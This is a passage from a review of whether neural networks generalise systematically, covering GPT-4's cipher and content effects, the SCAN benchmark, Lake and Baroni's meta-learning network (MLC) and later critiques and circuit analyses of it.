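| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |

These results are evidence against a perfectly abstract mechanism, but not against variables in general. A model could calculate the answer abstractly and then combine the result with how likely each word is in ordinary text. Suppose the calculation gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right word over a wrong one, but the odds in ordinary text are 100 to 1 for the wrong word. Multiplying these gives odds of 5 to 1 for the wrong word. Such a model would often get improbable answers wrong even though it had represented the roles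 correctly.

GPT-4's performance depends on how common a task is, which fits the mix-and-match account better. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence in which every letter had moved 13 places in the alphabet. When the letters had moved 12 places, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is almost unrelated to the original. A general rule for shifting letters should work equally well for 12 and 13. But the 13-place cipher is more than 100 times as common on the internet, so GPT-4 may have memorised the letter pairs for that cipher specifically.

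Yang and colleagues suggest a third possible explanation for content effects, that the variables themselves retain some information about the words that fill them. They note that people's reasoning also depends on content.

The successful interventions on GPT-OSS are compatible with the results for GPT-4. Before any intervention, GPT-OSS solved at least 94% of the problems in every task except syllogisms, and the sentences used ordinary words such as "doctor" and "lawyer". With material this easy, probability could have little effect on the results. Researchers could combine the two approaches by moving words into roles that make the sentence increasingly improbable. If the interventions then failed more often, they could check whether the role information was already distorted in the middle layers or lost its influence only near the output.

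## Can a network be trained to apply rules it has never seen?

A network with a rule for "twice" that applies to any verb should be able to carry out "jump twice" once it has learned "jump". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the SCAN commands to test this on the kind of network then common in machine translation. The networks did very well on new commands that resembled their training data, but almost all of them failed on "jump twice". Six years later, Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages, and it handled such commands almost perfectly. Researchers still dispute whether that network learned general rules or a larger stock of fragments.

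### The SCAN commands

A SCAN command has up to nine words, from a vocabulary of 13. The network has to translate it into a sequence of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times in a row |
| walk after jump | JUMP WALK |

"Walk", "run" and "look" work in the same way as "jump". There are 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni tested 180 designs of recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state. They held out different parts of the data in different experiments:

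| Commands held out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

When test commands are chosen at random, the whole commands are new but their parts appear in training. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" did not occur in training, but "jump opposite right" occurred 83 times in other training commands. Lake and Baroni wrote that networks can solve such cases with "mix-and-match" strategies. Training on only 4% of the commands gave about 93% accuracy.

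The results for "turn left" and "jump" differ because LTURN also appeared in the translations of other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump" alone. The networks could therefore learn how LTURN combines with other actions. In one network, the vector for "run" was close to the one for "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73, while the vector for "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to its nearest neighbour.

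Even the network's success with "turn left" did not seem to come from a rule. In a typical run, it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Accuracy on "jump" rose gradually as Lake and Baroni added longer commands that contained it, from 38.3% with eight such commands to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A network with a general rule for "twice" should not need dozens of examples for one verb.

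The "jump" test may be unfair, because nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledged this, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore used familiar words in new arrangements, such as "jump around right". According to Hupkes and colleagues, this follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. In 2019, *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* reported much better results from a specialised architecture.

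### Training on many small languages

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that networks fail such tests partly because ordinary training does not prepare them. Ordinary training only improves a network's answers to its training commands, and a network can answer those just as well with a solution that fails on "jump twice" as with a rule. Meta-learning instead trains a network on many small learning problems, called episodes, that all require the desired kind of generalisation.

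Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, called their version meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Each episode has its own randomly generated grammar, with four words that name colours and three function words that rearrange or repeat the colours around them. The network receives some study examples and a query as one input and has to produce the right sequence of colours. A miniature episode might contain these study examples:

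| Words | Colours |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki wif | GREEN RED |

The query is "zup fep kiki dax". The examples suggest that "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "zup fep" is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Kiki" seems to swap what is on either side of it, so the answer is RED YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Zup" appears only on its own in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN's training data.

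Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes, most with 14 study examples. Word meanings change between episodes. In the next episode, "dax" may mean BLUE and "fep" may name a colour, so memorised meanings are useless and the network has to work them out from the examples. Its parameters stay fixed during testing.

### Comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a task of this kind, with the three functions from the miniature episode. The participants studied 14 examples and answered ten queries. The table compares their answers with answers sampled from the network's probabilities.

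| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the grammar | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for outputs longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turn each word into one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with the swapping word that keep the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The best of ten training runs produced a network that answered every query correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. A transformer with ordinary training on the 14 examples answered none correctly. Lake and Baroni concluded that a standard network can be as systematic as people if it is optimised for compositional skills, and that they had therefore met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

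The human-like errors are weaker evidence than they appear, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make them. For about 20% of the training queries, they replaced the correct answer with either a word-by-word translation or a translation that could reverse the order of a function's arguments. They chose this percentage to match the human error rate. A symbolic model with the correct grammar and the same kinds of error predicted the participants' answers about as well as the network did (log-likelihood −357.2, against −358.1 for the network). This task therefore gives no reason to prefer the network over explicit rules applied with occasional mistakes.

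In a second task, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. The network predicted their guesses better than the symbolic model did, with a log-likelihood of −693.1 compared with −1,008.5. But the network had trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model used only three fixed tendencies.

MLC also reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. To create episodes, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the basic words, so that "jump" might mean LOOK in one episode and WALK in another. The network therefore practised commands such as "jump twice", but with "jump" meaning something other than JUMP. From these episodes it could learn that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does, which was information the original test did not provide.

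Shuffling did not help with longer outputs. The network failed on every command in SCAN's length test, and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark that tests translation of English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni accept that meta-learning alone does not let a standard network handle episodes unlike those it was trained on.

### Familiar functions in new grammars

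Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test grammars were. A test grammar counted as new even if it had the same functions as a training grammar, such as "repeat three times", "surround" and "swap", and differed only in the words for them. Ignoring these words, they found that 179 of the 200 validation grammars had a combination of functions that had already occurred in training.

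A network could therefore succeed by storing the combinations it was trained on and using the study examples only to work out which word stands for which function. This is the mix-and-match account with functions as the fragments. Comparing accuracy on those 179 grammars with accuracy on the other 21 would test this directly.

The objection applies less to the comparison with people. Lake and Baroni excluded the grammar used in that comparison from training, along with any version that only renamed its words and colours. The network had therefore never seen that combination of functions, although it had practised functions of each kind.

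Woydt and colleagues also found answers that fit no consistent rule. They ran each query in the validation episodes ten times, and in the three worst episodes the network's accuracy was only 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, it treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times". The only example of that word also contained the word for "three times", so the network had to separate their effects. However, several other examples made the meaning of "three times" clear. In another episode, the network sometimes grouped the words of a query differently when only the colours had changed.

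The tested version of the network had learned to make human-like errors, so some wrong answers were to be expected. But those errors were word-by-word translations and swapped arguments, neither of which turns "twice" into "three times". An accuracy of 41% is also far below that of its training data, where roughly 80% of answers were correct. However, these are the worst three of 200 episodes, so they do not show how often such failures occur.

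### Functions just outside the practised range

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided the problem of deliberate errors by testing a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They first kept the grammar and study examples from the comparison with people and changed only the query. They tried 100 random queries, each with many different assignments of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

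With the vocabulary of the miniature episode, the network could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". It often failed when "dax" replaced the first "zup", although the same steps then give YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. It got the "dax" query right for 46% of 4,320 assignments. Shuffling the order of the study examples, as Lake suggested, raised this to 64%. Counting a second possible reading of the query as correct raises the two figures to 70% and 86%.

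Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples. It was 62% for green but 16% for yellow. With shuffled examples, it ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. A rule that treats colours as values of a variable should work equally well for every colour.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, every function had produced between two and eight colours, and the network failed when the number was one or nine. With these functions, it could not even copy an answer that was among its study examples. Between two and eight, accuracy fell as the number rose, and longer functions had been rarer in training.

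They also trained new networks on different mixtures of functions. A network that was never trained on functions with four outputs could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training included functions with fewer and more outputs. A network trained equally often on every length from two to eight outputs had trouble generalising at all.

The failure with nine repetitions is the least surprising, because the network had never produced an output that long. The failures with one and four repetitions are stronger evidence that the network lacks a general rule for repetition, since neither requires a long output. However, Lake and Baroni reported that their best network could infer some functions it had not practised, so the limit may depend on which functions are missing from training.

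### A general procedure inside a small network

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) trained a smaller transformer, with two encoder and two decoder layers, on a similar task and examined its internal workings. The model reached 98% accuracy on 2,000 new episodes. These contained new combinations of colour names and functions, though some of the individual functions might have occurred in training.

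Suppose A is red, B is blue and D is pink, the study examples include "A S D = pink red", and the question is "B S A". The network matches pink, the first colour in the example's output, to D, the third symbol in its input. It then looks up the third symbol in the question, A, and outputs its colour, red. It repeats this for the next colour in the example and outputs blue.

Tang and colleagues found the attention heads that pass on these positions. When they switched off the heads that supply a symbol's position in the question, later heads no longer encoded that position clearly. The network therefore uses positions as variables that any symbol can fill, as the abstract-structure account requires.

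A network that used only this procedure would follow the example from one colour to the next, so if it can repeat a colour three or five times, it should also be able to repeat one four times. The networks that failed at four repetitions probably relied at least partly on whole patterns from training. Nobody has shown that those networks use the same procedure as Tang and colleagues' network, which had a simpler task with outputs of at most five colours.

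### Human behaviour or general rules?

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that researchers should judge networks by the same empirical standard as people, who also follow rules imperfectly. For example, people's knowledge of the world can interfere with their judgement of whether an argument is logically valid. A network that makes similar mistakes may therefore describe human thinking better than a perfect symbol system does. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and people, because a change in capitalisation or spelling can alter a language model's behaviour unexpectedly.

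This is a general defence of neural networks as models of the mind and does not address the failures that the two critiques report. Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a direct reply to either.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reject the human standard as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A person might stumble over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with someone called Bill, and still have a systematic ability to understand such sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain that ability, and Goodale and Mascarenhas think that training a network to imitate people's answers does not explain it. They add that the network trained only on correct answers, which might have represented the underlying ability without the human errors, was the one that failed their tests.

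Lake and Baroni have good evidence that their network behaves much like people on ten queries from one grammar, although its training included the main types of human error. They have not shown that it behaves like people more generally, because neither they nor their critics gave people the queries on which the network failed. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these two claims as one. Goodale and Mascarenhas think people who had learned to repeat a colour three and five times could probably also repeat it four times, but only an experiment can confirm this.

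We cannot tell from human errors whether the network has general rules. It depends on particular colours and practised numbers of repetitions, which is evidence that its rules are narrower than "repeat any colour any number of times". They are still more general than a list of stored word sequences, because the network can use words whose meanings change from one episode to the next.

### What counts as new

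The experiments also show that a test can be new at one level and familiar at another. The MLC results in the table come from different versions of the network, so the rows are not a controlled comparison.

| What is new | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole command, but not its parts | Random SCAN commands | 99.8% for the best recurrent network |
| The use of a word with familiar functions | "Jump twice" | 1.2% for the best recurrent network, 99.8% for MLC |
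| The combination of practised functions | The grammar in the comparison with people | All ten queries right in the best run, but only 51 of 100 other queries always right |
| A function between practised ones | Repeating a colour four times | Unreliable |
| A function outside the practised range | Repeating a colour once or nine times | Failure |

Success in one row does not imply success in the next, so anyone who claims that a network generalises to unseen rules should state whether the words, the combination of functions or the functions themselves are new. Pruthi and colleagues address a similar problem by requiring that a new combination compute a new function. That requirement would not be enough here, because a new grammar can translate sentences in a way that no training grammar did and still consist entirely of functions practised in training.

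A program generated all of MLC's training episodes, so researchers could check whether its test grammars were new. They cannot do the same for GPT-4, which, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas, scored 58% on the task in Lake and Baroni's supplement. Even with a perfect score, GPT-4 might have recognised functions it already knew rather than inferred them from the examples.
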